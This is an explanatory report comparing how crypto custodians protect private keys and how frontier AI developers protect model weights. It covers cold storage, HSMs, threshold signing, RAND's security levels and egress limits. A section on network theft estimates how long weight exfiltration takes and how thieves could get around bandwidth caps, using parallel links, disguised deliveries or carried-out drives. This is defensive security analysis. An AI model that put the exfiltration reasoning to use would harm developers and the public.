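# Security at Major Crypto Custodians and at Frontier AI Developers Compared

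## What custodians and AI developers protect, and how security is graded

The most valuable possession of a cryptocurrency custodian or a frontier AI developer is secret data. A custodian holds private keys for other people. These are secret numbers that authorize cryptocurrency transfers, so anyone who obtains a key can spend the coins it controls. A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow anyone who obtains them to run it. Both industries therefore face some of the same thieves, including hackers who work for governments, and use mostly the same defenses: isolated machines, tamper-resistant hardware, rules requiring several people to approve an action, monitoring and outside audits.

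### Private keys and transfers

A private key is a very large number that a computer picks at random. In Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies, it is 256 binary digits long, which allows too many possibilities for anyone to guess a key. Software uses the private key *k* to compute a public key *P* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve. This calculation is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it, so the owner can publish *P* without revealing *k*. A shorter code computed from the public key serves as an address, which is roughly like an account number. The blockchain, a ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers, records which coins belong to which address.

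To make a payment, the owner's software writes a message that names the recipient and the amount, then uses the private key to sign it. The software sends only the message and the signature to the network, where each computer checks the signature against the public key. The check succeeds only if the signer had the private key and the message has not changed since it was signed. If the check succeeds and the owner has not already spent the coins, the computers update the ledger. They do not check what the owner intended, so a signature is valid even if a thief made it with a stolen key or the owner misunderstood the message.

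A bank can reverse a payment because it keeps the ledger, but a blockchain has no central party that can do this. The network groups transfers into blocks, and each block contains a short fingerprint of the one before it. Anyone who altered an old transfer would break the fingerprint of every later block, and the other computers on the network would reject the result. Ordinarily, transferred coins come back only if the new holder signs a new transfer.

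Stolen coins can occasionally be taken back or frozen. In 2016 most of Ethereum's participants agreed to install software that took back coins from one large theft, and those who refused kept using the old ledger as a separate currency. Some tokens also have an issuer who can freeze them. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs published *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* the day after a theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026. It reports that issuers of stablecoins (tokens pegged to an ordinary currency) and a committee with emergency powers over one network froze nearly $2.7 billion. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them.

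### Three kinds of key holder

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses, displays balances and signs transactions. The coins exist only as ledger entries. A hot wallet keeps its keys on networked machines so that it can sign at any moment, while a cold wallet keeps them offline. News coverage tends to use "crypto firms" for three quite different kinds of business, which do not all run the same kind of wallet for the same purpose.

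Specialist custodians sell safekeeping of coins to investment funds, companies and other institutions. The ones relevant here operate under a trust or bank charter, a license that places them under a financial supervisor. Examples are Anchorage Digital Bank, which has a US federal charter, and Coinbase's custody subsidiary, which New York State chartered as a trust company. Their clients tend to move large sums infrequently, so they can tolerate slow, heavily supervised withdrawals.

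An exchange is a marketplace where customers deposit coins to trade them. The exchange holds the keys, and the customer has a claim on the exchange. Customers withdraw at all hours and expect their coins within minutes, which pushes exchanges to keep part of their holdings in hot wallets. Thieves emptied the hot wallets of the exchange Bitget in September 2026, taking $351.6 million, according to *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026).

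Wallet software suppliers write the programs that others use to sign transactions. A supplier may hold none of its customers' keys, but its code prepares each transaction and displays it to the person who approves it. Anyone who tampers with that code can show an honest signer something different from what they are signing, which is how thieves robbed the exchange Bybit in 2025.

This distinction affects what we can infer from a theft. TRM Labs attributes $9.1 billion of the total North Korea has stolen to five thefts, from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin. Four of those victims are exchanges, and Ronin is a network whose bridge, a program for moving tokens between blockchains, held the stolen coins. None is a chartered specialist. Chartered specialists may have better security or expose fewer keys to the internet, or thieves may have found enough easier targets elsewhere. In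 any case, the record of exchanges doesn't represent the whole custody business, and a specialist's audit certificate is not evidence that an exchange is secure.

### Model weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a fixed arrangement of calculations, called its architecture, and a vast quantity of numbers that fill it in. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model performs well on enormous amounts of data. The final numbers are the product, and they are stored in files that a computer can copy like any others.

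The standard work on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND. It concentrates on weights because a thief who has them can skip the computing power, data and research that went into building the model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and the architecture, which many employees know and which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. These prices are from early 2024, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures.

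The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. Ordinary customers send requests to the developer's servers, where the company can refuse a request, look for patterns of misuse or close an account. It can do none of this when the stolen copy runs on somebody else's machines, and it cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

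Keys and weights differ in several ways that affect how a firm can guard them. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper, while frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or block on its way out. A key is needed only for signing, but a commercial model's weights have to be available on servers around the clock. A theft of coins shows on a public ledger within minutes, whereas the owner of copied weights may never learn of the theft because the originals stay in place. Coin theft harms the exchange and its customers, and money can in principle make up the loss. RAND is concerned that the harm from stolen weights may fall on the public, so that one company's private judgment about acceptable risk affects people it does not serve.

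North Korean groups are a threat to both crypto custodians and AI developers. The FBI blames one group, TraderTraitor, for both the $1.5 billion Bybit theft and the $6.3 billion Binance theft, according to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026). *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (Axios, 2026) reports that a malicious software update that got into one of OpenAI's internal tools in March 2026 was part of a campaign Google linked to a North Korean group. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026).

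### What security maturity means

This report compares custodians and AI developers by security maturity, which depends on which attackers a firm's controls would stop, how consistently the firm applies those controls, and who has checked them. A list of the security products a firm has bought reveals little about whether it would withstand an attempted theft.

Consistency matters as much as design, because thieves look for the exception. RAND gives the example of a developer whose security is comprehensive except for an extra, less protected copy of the weights somewhere on its network. A thief can take that copy and avoid the other defenses. Strong protection against one kind of attack also does not make up for weak protection against another, so a developer with excellent software security can still be vulnerable to a bribed employee.

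RAND asks for more independent and more adversarial security checks at higher levels of its scale. Internal reviews are enough at the lowest level. The second level requires outside reviewers, and the third requires an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and instructions to test what an insider could do. At levels above that, the firm should stage its own attempts to smuggle weights out, and its testers should have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

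### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

RAND groups attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and access behind an operation. It also defines five security levels for systems, SL1 to SL5, based on the class of attacker a system is likely to withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind the attack | Example of a required control |
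|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication: a password alone does not open an account |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own hacking tools | Weights stay on servers and never on local devices |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with real access | Authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
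| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state help such as intercepted communications | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights not in production use sit on a completely isolated network |

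The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has every control from the three levels below. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, on the assumption that a state attacker will know ways through some of them that the defender doesn't. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

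OC3 covers both a team of ten professional hackers with no foothold in the company and a single disgruntled researcher who has little money but a valid login. RAND puts them in one category because defending against either takes a similar investment, but it acknowledges that the specific measures overlap only in part. A firm could therefore be strong against one and weak against the other, and a rating of "nearly SL3" would not show which.

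The classes describe operations rather than the countries behind them, so a government capable of an OC5 campaign may rob an exchange with an OC3 effort if that is enough. To determine which security level would have prevented a theft that the FBI attributes to North Korea, one therefore has to know how the thieves got in. Cost is unlikely to deter such thieves, though. The amount stolen from Binance was more than six times the OC5 budget ceiling, so even the most expensive kind of operation could have paid for itself if the thieves managed to launder a good part of the proceeds. Stolen weights have no comparable cash price, and a state would need some other reason to spend as much on them.

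### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security industry figures and specialists in insider threats. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies. The study could therefore draw on people who know the systems, but many of those who helped define the security levels worked for the companies that would be graded against them.

After defining the attacker classes, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. The researchers generally included a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack, or if several experts told them of secret cases. They also included some new techniques, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought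 likely to emerge.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They were to assume a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, and to count an attack as a success if it brought the thief nearer to the weights, even as one step of many. These scores were the starting point for placing each defense on the scale, and further rounds of consultation adjusted the result. A control enters at the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 on the vector it is meant to block. For example, if a technique scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defense against it becomes a requirement at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors followed that general pattern, out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

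RAND's scale organizes expert opinion. RAND describes its scores as a "center of mass" rather than true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND did not derive the levels from a count of past break-ins at firms. Such a count would be misleading for state attacks, because most of them never become public.

The experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but differed over the details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some held that the SL3 controls would be enough against everyone, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This uncertainty matters because it begins near the current level of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the security reviews described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* place at or just below SL3.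 RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Using the scale for custodians

RAND wrote the scale for model weights, and the 2024 experts did not consider applying it to custodians. Some controls carry over with little change, such as guarded premises, insider-threat programs and scrutiny of suppliers. Others lose their meaning, such as a cap on the rate at which data leaves a building, which seriously hinders the theft of terabytes of model weights but does nothing to stop the theft of a 32-byte private key. Cold wallets are normally kept completely isolated from the internet, a control RAND reserves for SL5, so a custodian could meet one of the scale's hardest requirements and still have mediocre security.

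A more serious gap is that the 2024 study covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights but excludes attacks on a system's integrity, which make it do the wrong thing while its secrets stay secret. Those attacks are central for a custodian, because a thief who gets authorized staff to sign the wrong message can take the coins without the key.

RAND has since extended the scale once itself, which shows how much work an extension takes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which exist in conversations and people's heads as well as in files. The paper keeps the five attacker classes but revises the rest. Its new catalog has 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how, and it adds controls and gives the new levels a separate name. According to the paper, the same company might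 reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

The attacker classes apply easily to custodians because they describe the thief's people, time, money and access, which don't depend on the target. The lists of controls, however, are written for a particular asset, terabytes of model weights on busy servers. Evidence from thefts and audits can support a judgment that a custodian would stop an OC3 attacker, but saying that the custodian "is at SL3" would grade it against controls designed for model weights.

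## Keeping keys offline while model weights stay in use

A private key is needed only when coins leave an address. Anyone can send coins to that address while the key is locked in a safe, because the recipient does not have to sign the transaction. A custodian can therefore accept deposits without touching its offline keys, and it can make the occasional withdrawal slow and heavily supervised. Model weights, by contrast, are in constant use while a model is in service.

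### How cold storage works

The procedure starts on an air-gapped computer, meaning one with no network connection. It generates random bits and turns them into a private key, or into a seed, a single random number from which wallet software can calculate a series of keys. Good randomness matters as much as isolation, because a thief who could reproduce those bits could calculate the key without entering the building. The computer then calculates the public key and address, and staff carry only those out.

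Under 2023 guidelines from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), licensed exchanges must generate keys that nobody can reproduce. Where practicable, they should generate the keys offline and in a secure environment such as a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request without releasing it.

A custodian needs backups because losing the only copy of a key means losing the coins for good, but every complete backup gives thieves another target. The SFC addresses this by having custodians distribute their backups. A disaster at the main site must not destroy the backups, and nobody should be able to rebuild a key from those at a single location. No one person may have access to a whole key or seed, and the rules for access to a backup must be as strict as those for the original.

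The keys then go into storage. Japan's Financial Services Agency, in its *Guideline for Supervision of Crypto-Asset Exchange Service Providers* (2021), directs supervisors to check that keys on paper or hardware are kept in a locked room or safe that only authorized staff can enter. If an exchange uses several keys for one transfer, it should store each in a different place. An August 2025 circular from Hong Kong's regulator gives more detailed examples of good practice. According to the law firm Charltons, in *New SFC Custody Requirements for VATPs*, these include a vault that has multifactor authentication on its door and contains both an air-gapped HSM and the signing terminal.

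To move coins out, staff have to bring the transfer to the key, which stays in the vault. A networked computer looks up which coins the wallet holds and drafts a transfer with the recipient, the amount and the fee. An employee copies the draft onto a USB stick, or displays it as a QR code for a camera on the offline machine. Inside the vault, the terminal shows the details to the people who must approve them, and the HSM signs the transfer. The signature, usually about 64 bytes, goes back the same way, and the networked computer attaches it to the draft and broadcasts the transfer.

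Moving a draft transaction onto the offline device and moving the signature off it both carry some risk. A USB stick can bring in malicious software along with the draft. A QR code leaves less room to hide anything, because it holds at most about three kilobytes and staff can read it with a second device. On the way out, the signature can reveal the key. Each signature depends on a number that the signing device is supposed to pick unpredictably. If someone has tampered with the device so that a thief can predict this number, the thief can calculate the key from signatures on the public ledger. Charltons reports that changing the code on Hong Kong's air-gapped devices should require physical access to them.

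Keeping keys offline also doesn't ensure that a draft transaction is legitimate, and a signature on a fraudulent transfer is as valid as any other. The Hong Kong circular is meant to address this with checks of the transaction data on air-gapped devices inside the vault. Charltons Quantum adds that exchanges must keep lists of approved withdrawal addresses and run several independent checks.

The circular also bars smart contracts from cold wallets, as the law firm Mallesons explains. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold coins and release them under coded conditions. Anyone online can send it instructions, so coins that depend on one remain exposed to flaws in the program even when every key is offline. Bybit kept the coins it lost in 2025 in a wallet that relied on a smart contract.

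### How much exchanges must keep cold

Since May 2020, Japan has required exchanges, in principle, to keep customers' coins in cold wallets. Under an order of Japan's Cabinet Office (2017), since amended, an exchange may keep in hot wallets only the minimum it needs to serve customers smoothly, and never more than 5% of their coins by value. It must also own coins equal to the customer coins in its hot wallets, as security for customers' claims, according to JD Supra's *Japanese Cryptocurrency Update*.

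Hong Kong's limit is tighter. The SFC's guidelines require exchanges to keep 98% of client assets in cold storage, with exceptions only case by case, and to minimize transfers out of it. Exchanges must also arrange insurance, reserves or bank guarantees that cover all client coins in hot wallets and half of those in cold storage. The lower figure suggests that the regulator considers cold storage safer but still thinks it needs some cover.

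These percentages are legal limits and do not measure how much exchanges actually keep in hot wallets. Customers of Japanese exchanges had more than 5 trillion yen on deposit in October 2025, according to the Financial System Council's *Report by the Working Group on Crypto-asset Systems* (2025). If every exchange used its full allowance, hot wallets would hold more than 250 billion yen, or well over $1 billion.

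The definition of "cold" storage also allows some variation. The Japanese order describes a device "always disconnected from the internet", or a paper record, but also accepts technical measures of equivalent strength. The Financial System Council's English version describes devices that are not constantly connected, which could include one that occasionally goes online. Two exchanges that both report 95% cold storage may therefore run quite different systems.

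Japanese regulators no longer think cold storage is enough. The Financial Services Agency's *Policy Approaches to Strengthen Cybersecurity for Cryptoasset Exchange Services* (2026) observes that recent thefts did not necessarily involve stolen keys. Thieves have deceived staff or broken into contractors instead, and some prepared their intrusions well in advance, undetected. The agency concludes that exchanges have to secure their whole supply chain, including outside firms that build or run their systems.

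Even so, nobody in this debate proposes dropping the requirement. The working group proposes carrying the cold-wallet rule over into Japan's securities law, according to an overview from the Financial Services Agency (2026). Cold storage remains the minimum because it is very effective against one kind of theft, the copying of a key over a network.

### Why weights in service cannot go into a vault

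A request to an AI model resembles a withdrawal in that a message goes to the secret and a result comes back, but this happens far more often with a model. To produce each token, the servers run the text so far through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights at each one, so a page of text takes hundreds of rounds. The weights have to stay in the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that do this arithmetic, for as long as customers expect answers. No employee can carry requests into a vault at that rate or read each one before it goes in.

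Serving a model also spreads its weights over a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An accelerator typically holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so the operator splits each copy across several chips and runs many copies to serve many customers at once.

Much of the hardware belongs to other companies. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service as the ways for customers to reach Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, and its older commercial models. Selling a model through a cloud company does not prove that a separate copy of the weights sits in that company's data centers, but a developer that runs its models on several clouds depends on isolation that other firms help to build and operate. The SFC, by contrast, requires exchanges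 to store their clients' keys in Hong Kong.

Anthropic warns that its attack surface expands as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security is not equally mature, according to a security blog's summary of the company's risk report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Each new site needs the same network rules and monitoring, and an error at one site can expose the same model that the others protect.

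A developer can serve a model from an isolated network if its customers are on that network too. Anthropic offers Claude Gov, a version of its models, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and has to work from an accredited network. A company can't serve the general public this way. The isolation also gives limited protection, because Anthropic built the most capable version of Claude Gov from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it also sold commercially. A thief who wanted roughly those capabilities could try to steal an ordinary commercial copy instead.

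### Substitutes for isolation

A developer can't take model weights offline while they are in use, but it can try to keep fewer copies, put barriers around those copies and limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the closest equivalent to cold storage. Most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, as RAND points out, so a researcher rarely needs a separate copy. Weights that nobody is using can go offline, as SL5 requires, which could include those of a retired model or one the developer has decided to withhold. Taking weights offline helps less with a new flagship model, because developers also use their best models internally. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic used it internally for tasks including coding and generating data.

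Network segmentation divides a company's systems into zones and restricts traffic between them, so an intruder who takes over an office laptop still has to get through another barrier to reach the servers that hold weights. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the login is valid, so stolen credentials alone aren't enough to perform them.

Limits on storage location address a simpler kind of theft, in which someone with access to the weights copies them to a storage account they rent from the same cloud provider. The files could stay inside the provider's network and never cross the connection where the developer measures outgoing traffic. Anthropic uses the cloud providers' policy controls to block writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

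Egress limits cap how much data can leave a group of servers in a given time. They work because answers are tiny compared with model weights. A connection of 1 megabit per second carries 125,000 characters each second, or around 20,000 English words, before overhead for encryption and formatting. A developer can therefore set a cap that lets the servers answer many customers at once but makes copying the whole model very slow. The cap has to be higher if the answers include images, audio or video.

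Anthropic named egress limits among its protections in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards for its more capable models, and the February 2026 report describes them again. The company claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect, and it does not disclose how low they are. The August report lists the same ten main controls, according to rud.is, but Anthropic removed caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have important exceptions.

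### How long a theft takes over the network

The minimum time to send a model's weights out is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by the connection speed. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each come to 8 trillion bits, about 31 billion times the size of a 256-bit private key.

| Speed of the connection | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|
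| 10 gigabits per second | 26 billionths of a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 millionths of a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 0.26 thousandths of a second | 93 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | a quarter of a second | about 250 years |

No usable limit on outbound bandwidth protects a key, but a cap can greatly slow the theft of model weights. At 10 gigabits per second, the theft could be over before an analyst has looked into the first alarm. At 1 megabit per second, defenders have three months to notice a steady, unexplained flow of data. The cap only delays the theft, so a developer that isn't watching the connection will still lose the weights.

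The table assumes that the thief sends the file unchanged. A thief could first store each number in 4 bits rather than 8, which would cut 93 days to 46 with some loss of quality. Larger models would take longer to send. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and a three-terabyte model would take more than nine months at 1 megabit per second.

Using several connections is a more serious way around the limit. A cap of 1 megabit per second on each of 50 server groups allows 50 megabits per second overall. A thief who controlled all 50 groups could send a different part of the model through each and finish in less than two days. The more customers a developer serves, the higher its total allowance has to be. A service that sends out 20 million words a second needs about 1 gigabit per second, enough to carry the trillion-parameter model in a little over two hours. To use that capacity,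 the thief would have to break into a large part of the service. Unless the thief also disguised the weights as ordinary answers, sending them would displace so many real answers that customers would complain.

An egress limit does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive. Carrying a terabyte out of the building in an hour is equivalent to an average network transfer rate of 2.2 gigabits per second. Protection against this kind of theft has to come from guards, locked racks and disabled ports.

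Finally, developers have to send each new model to every data center that will run it. At 100 megabits per second, each delivery of a one-terabyte model would take nearly a day, so a developer will want a faster route for approved deliveries. An intruder who can add a destination to that route, or disguise a theft as a delivery, can steal weights at the faster speed. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on who can authorize a bulk transfer.

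Custodians isolate their keys better than AI developers isolate their weights, at least for coins in cold storage. A thief on the internet has no direct connection to a key in a vault, whereas frontier model weights sit on machines that exchange data with the outside world all day. Weights are harder to carry off, however, because of their size. An intruder can copy an unprotected key in a moment, but one who reaches the weights still has to move terabytes past whatever limits and monitoring the developer has in place.

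Hot wallet keys are online and tiny, so neither isolation nor size protects them. Judged on those two factors alone, the coins that exchanges keep in hot wallets for quick withdrawals, like those Bitget lost in September 2026, are easier to steal than frontier model weights.

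## Hardware and split keys that use a secret without revealing it

A custodian needs a private key to move coins. An ordinary computer has to load the key into memory to use it, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy it from there. Custodians can avoid this by keeping the key inside a hardware security module (HSM) or by dividing it among several machines that sign jointly. Both methods work well because a key is tiny and a signature takes very little arithmetic. Model weights are large and take much more computation to use, so AI developers have to rely on a weaker tool, confidential computing.

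### What a hardware security module does

An HSM is a small computer in a tamper-resistant case. Staff usually create the key inside it, using the device's own source of random numbers, so no copy exists anywhere else. The HSM stores the key under a label, and the custodian's software refers to the key by that label.

To sign a transfer, the software logs in to the HSM and sends the key's label and a hash of the transaction. A hash is a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in Bitcoin and Ethereum, that changes completely if anyone alters the transaction. The HSM checks that the login is allowed to use the key, calculates the signature in its own memory and sends it back. For backup, the HSM can export the key in encrypted form for another HSM to load.

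An intruder who takes over the custodian's software can therefore request signatures but can't copy the key. Cutting the intruder's connection to the HSM prevents further signatures, but by then a single signature may have emptied a wallet. The HSM can't read the recipient or amount from a hash, so it can enforce the custodian's rules, such as a withdrawal limit, only if it receives the whole transaction and has software to interpret it.

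Buyers usually judge an HSM by its level under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices and software. NIST, which publishes the standard, describes four levels of increasing security across 11 areas, including physical protection, operator logins, firmware and key handling. The table shows the main physical and login requirements, as summarized by the security testing company atsec (2019).

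| Level | Physical protection | Operator login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None required |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | By role or by individual |
| 3 | Strong case that resists probing; a response if someone opens a cover or door | By individual |
| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole device; protection against induced faults and abnormal voltage or temperature | Multifactor |

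A device that detects tampering normally erases its keys. Levels 3 and 4 of the standard therefore cover attacks by a thief who already has the device on a workbench, which matters for the comparison with AI hardware below.

A validation confirms that a defined module has passed laboratory testing and a government review, as the HSM manufacturer Entrust explains in *What Is FIPS 140-3?* (2026). It does not cover the rest of the custodian's system, such as the software that drafts transactions or how staff protect their logins. A level 4 HSM will sign a fraudulent transfer if the request comes from an account with permission to use the key.

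### Splitting a key into shares

An HSM still leaves the whole key in one place. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split a key among three people so that any two can recover it but one alone learns nothing about it.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, in which the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again at 0, like hours on a clock. Suppose the secret is 5. The person dividing it picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line 5 + 3*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. Each holder receives a different point on the line:

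- Holder 1 receives (1, 8).
- Holder 2 receives (2, 11).
- Holder 3 receives (3, 14).

Any two points determine the line. Holders 1 and 2 see that it rises by 3 in one step, so they subtract 3 from 8 to get 5. Holders 2 and 3 see the same slope and go back two steps from 11, subtracting 6 to get 5. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, and subtract 3 from 8 to get 5.

One point isn't enough to find the secret. Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through (1, 8). The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, or 12 with a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, so a single share doesn't rule out any of them. For real keys, the modulus is a prime of about 256 bits. To require three shares instead of two, the custodian uses a parabola in place of the line.

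Secret sharing suits the scattered backups that Hong Kong's regulator requires, because the custodian can lose one of the three shares and still rebuild the key, and a thief who steals only one share gains nothing. It is less suitable for everyday signing, because two holders have to bring their shares together on one machine and rebuild the key, which an intruder on that machine could then copy.

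### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signing removes that moment because each machine uses its share to calculate part of a signature, and only these parts are combined. The arithmetic is simplest for Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin has accepted since 2021. In the usual notation, *x* is the private key and *k* is a random number used for only one signature.

A single signer with the whole key picks *k* and calculates *R* = *kG*, where *G* is the same fixed point on a curve that turns a private key into a public key. The signer then hashes *R*, the public key *P* and the message to get a number *e*, and calculates

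*s* = *k* + *e*·*x*.

The signature consists of *R* and *s*. Anyone can check it by testing whether *sG* = *R* + *eP*, which requires neither secret number.

Now suppose that two machines hold *x*1 and *x*2, which add up to *x*. Each picks its own random number, *k*1 or *k*2, and sends the other only *k*1*G* or *k*2*G*. Adding these points gives *R*, so both machines can work out *e*. They then produce the partial signatures *k*1 + *e*·*x*1 and *k*2 + *e*·*x*2. The sum is

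(*k*1 + *e*·*x*1) + (*k*2 + *e*·*x*2) = (*k*1 + *k*2) + *e*·(*x*1 + *x*2) = *k* + *e*·*x*.

This is exactly what a single signer would have produced, and the network can't tell the difference.

The shares from the earlier example illustrate this. Holders 1 and 2 could recover their secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, so holder 1 uses *x*1 = 2 × 8 = 16 and holder 2 uses *x*2 = −11, which is 6 modulo 17. Let *k*1 = 4, *k*2 = 6 and *e* = 3. Holder 1 calculates 4 + 3 × 16 = 52, which is 1 modulo 17, and holder 2 calculates 6 + 3 × 6 = 24, which is 7. The parts add up to 8. A signer with the whole key would get the same result from 4 + 6 + 3 × 5 = 25, but the two holders get it without ever reconstructing the secret.

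A partial signature doesn't reveal the share behind it, because it is one equation with two unknowns, the share and the random number. If a machine uses the same random number twice, subtracting one partial signature from the other exposes the share. Practical protocols also make each machine commit to its random number before it sees the other's contribution, so that neither can choose one to its advantage. The machines can also create their shares separately, so that the whole key never exists.

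Ethereum and older types of Bitcoin address use a different signature scheme, ECDSA, which is harder to split. Its formula multiplies two secrets. If each machine holds part of both, the product includes terms that combine one machine's part with the other's, and neither machine can calculate those terms alone. The machines have to exchange encrypted intermediate results, which makes the protocols longer and easier to get wrong. In 2023 researchers at Fireblocks, a wallet software supplier, disclosed flaws in widely used threshold ECDSA systems that could have let someone who controlled one share extract the whole key.

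The large custodians have made different choices. Anchorage Digital describes a custody system built around HSMs. Coinbase uses threshold signing and published the code for its threshold-signing library in 2025. Fireblocks divides keys for threshold signing and keeps its own shares in SGX, an isolated area inside some Intel processors. BitGo offers both threshold wallets and multisignature wallets, which use several complete keys. These descriptions come from the companies themselves and don't show how well each one controls who can request a signature.

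### Why weights cannot be split as cheaply

In principle, two machines could run a model without either holding its weights. Much of a model's work is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. The weights *W* could be split so that one machine held *W*1 and the other *W*2, with *W*1 + *W*2 = *W*. Each machine could then multiply its part by the input *a*, and *W*1·*a* + *W*2·*a* would equal *W*·*a*, as in the Schnorr example.

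Between these multiplications, a model applies functions that the two machines can't compute by each working on its own number and then adding the results. One simple example is a function that replaces every negative number with zero. If the machines hold 5 and −3, the true value is 2, and the function should leave it as 2. But if each machine applies the function to its own number, they get 5 and 0, which add up to 5.

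If the machines combined their results before applying the function, they would have the inputs and outputs of each layer, which reveal its weights. For example, an output of 6 from an input of 2 reveals a weight of 3, and enough such pairs reveal a whole layer. To prevent this, the machines also have to keep the intermediate values in shares. Every multiplication then involves two split numbers, which produces the same mixed terms that complicate ECDSA.

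A signature involves only a few such multiplications, while a model that uses all of its trillion weights involves a trillion for every token. The many models that use only some of their weights at a time still need billions. The machines also have to exchange messages at every layer. With 100 layers and 10 milliseconds per exchange, the messages alone would take at least a second per token. Putting the machines side by side would cut the delay but make it easier for one intruder to reach both.

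The shares also take up more space. These systems commonly calculate modulo 2^64, so each share of a one-byte weight takes eight bytes. Two machines holding a one-terabyte model would together need 16 terabytes. By comparison, splitting a private key adds a few dozen bytes.

Another approach, homomorphic encryption, performs the calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs judge that the method isn't mature enough for the scale and speed that AI services require.

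Weights are much easier to protect in storage than in use. A developer can encrypt the file with a 256-bit key, then keep that key in an HSM or divide it into shares, as a custodian would. A thief who took the encrypted file couldn't use it without the key. This protection ends when a server decrypts the weights to run the model.

### Confidential computing for weights in use

Confidential computing is meant to cover that remaining stage. The processor runs the model in an enclave, an area of memory that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that neither the machine's administrator nor its operating system can read it. Before sending the enclave the key to the weights, the developer needs evidence that it is genuine and runs the right program, which attestation provides.

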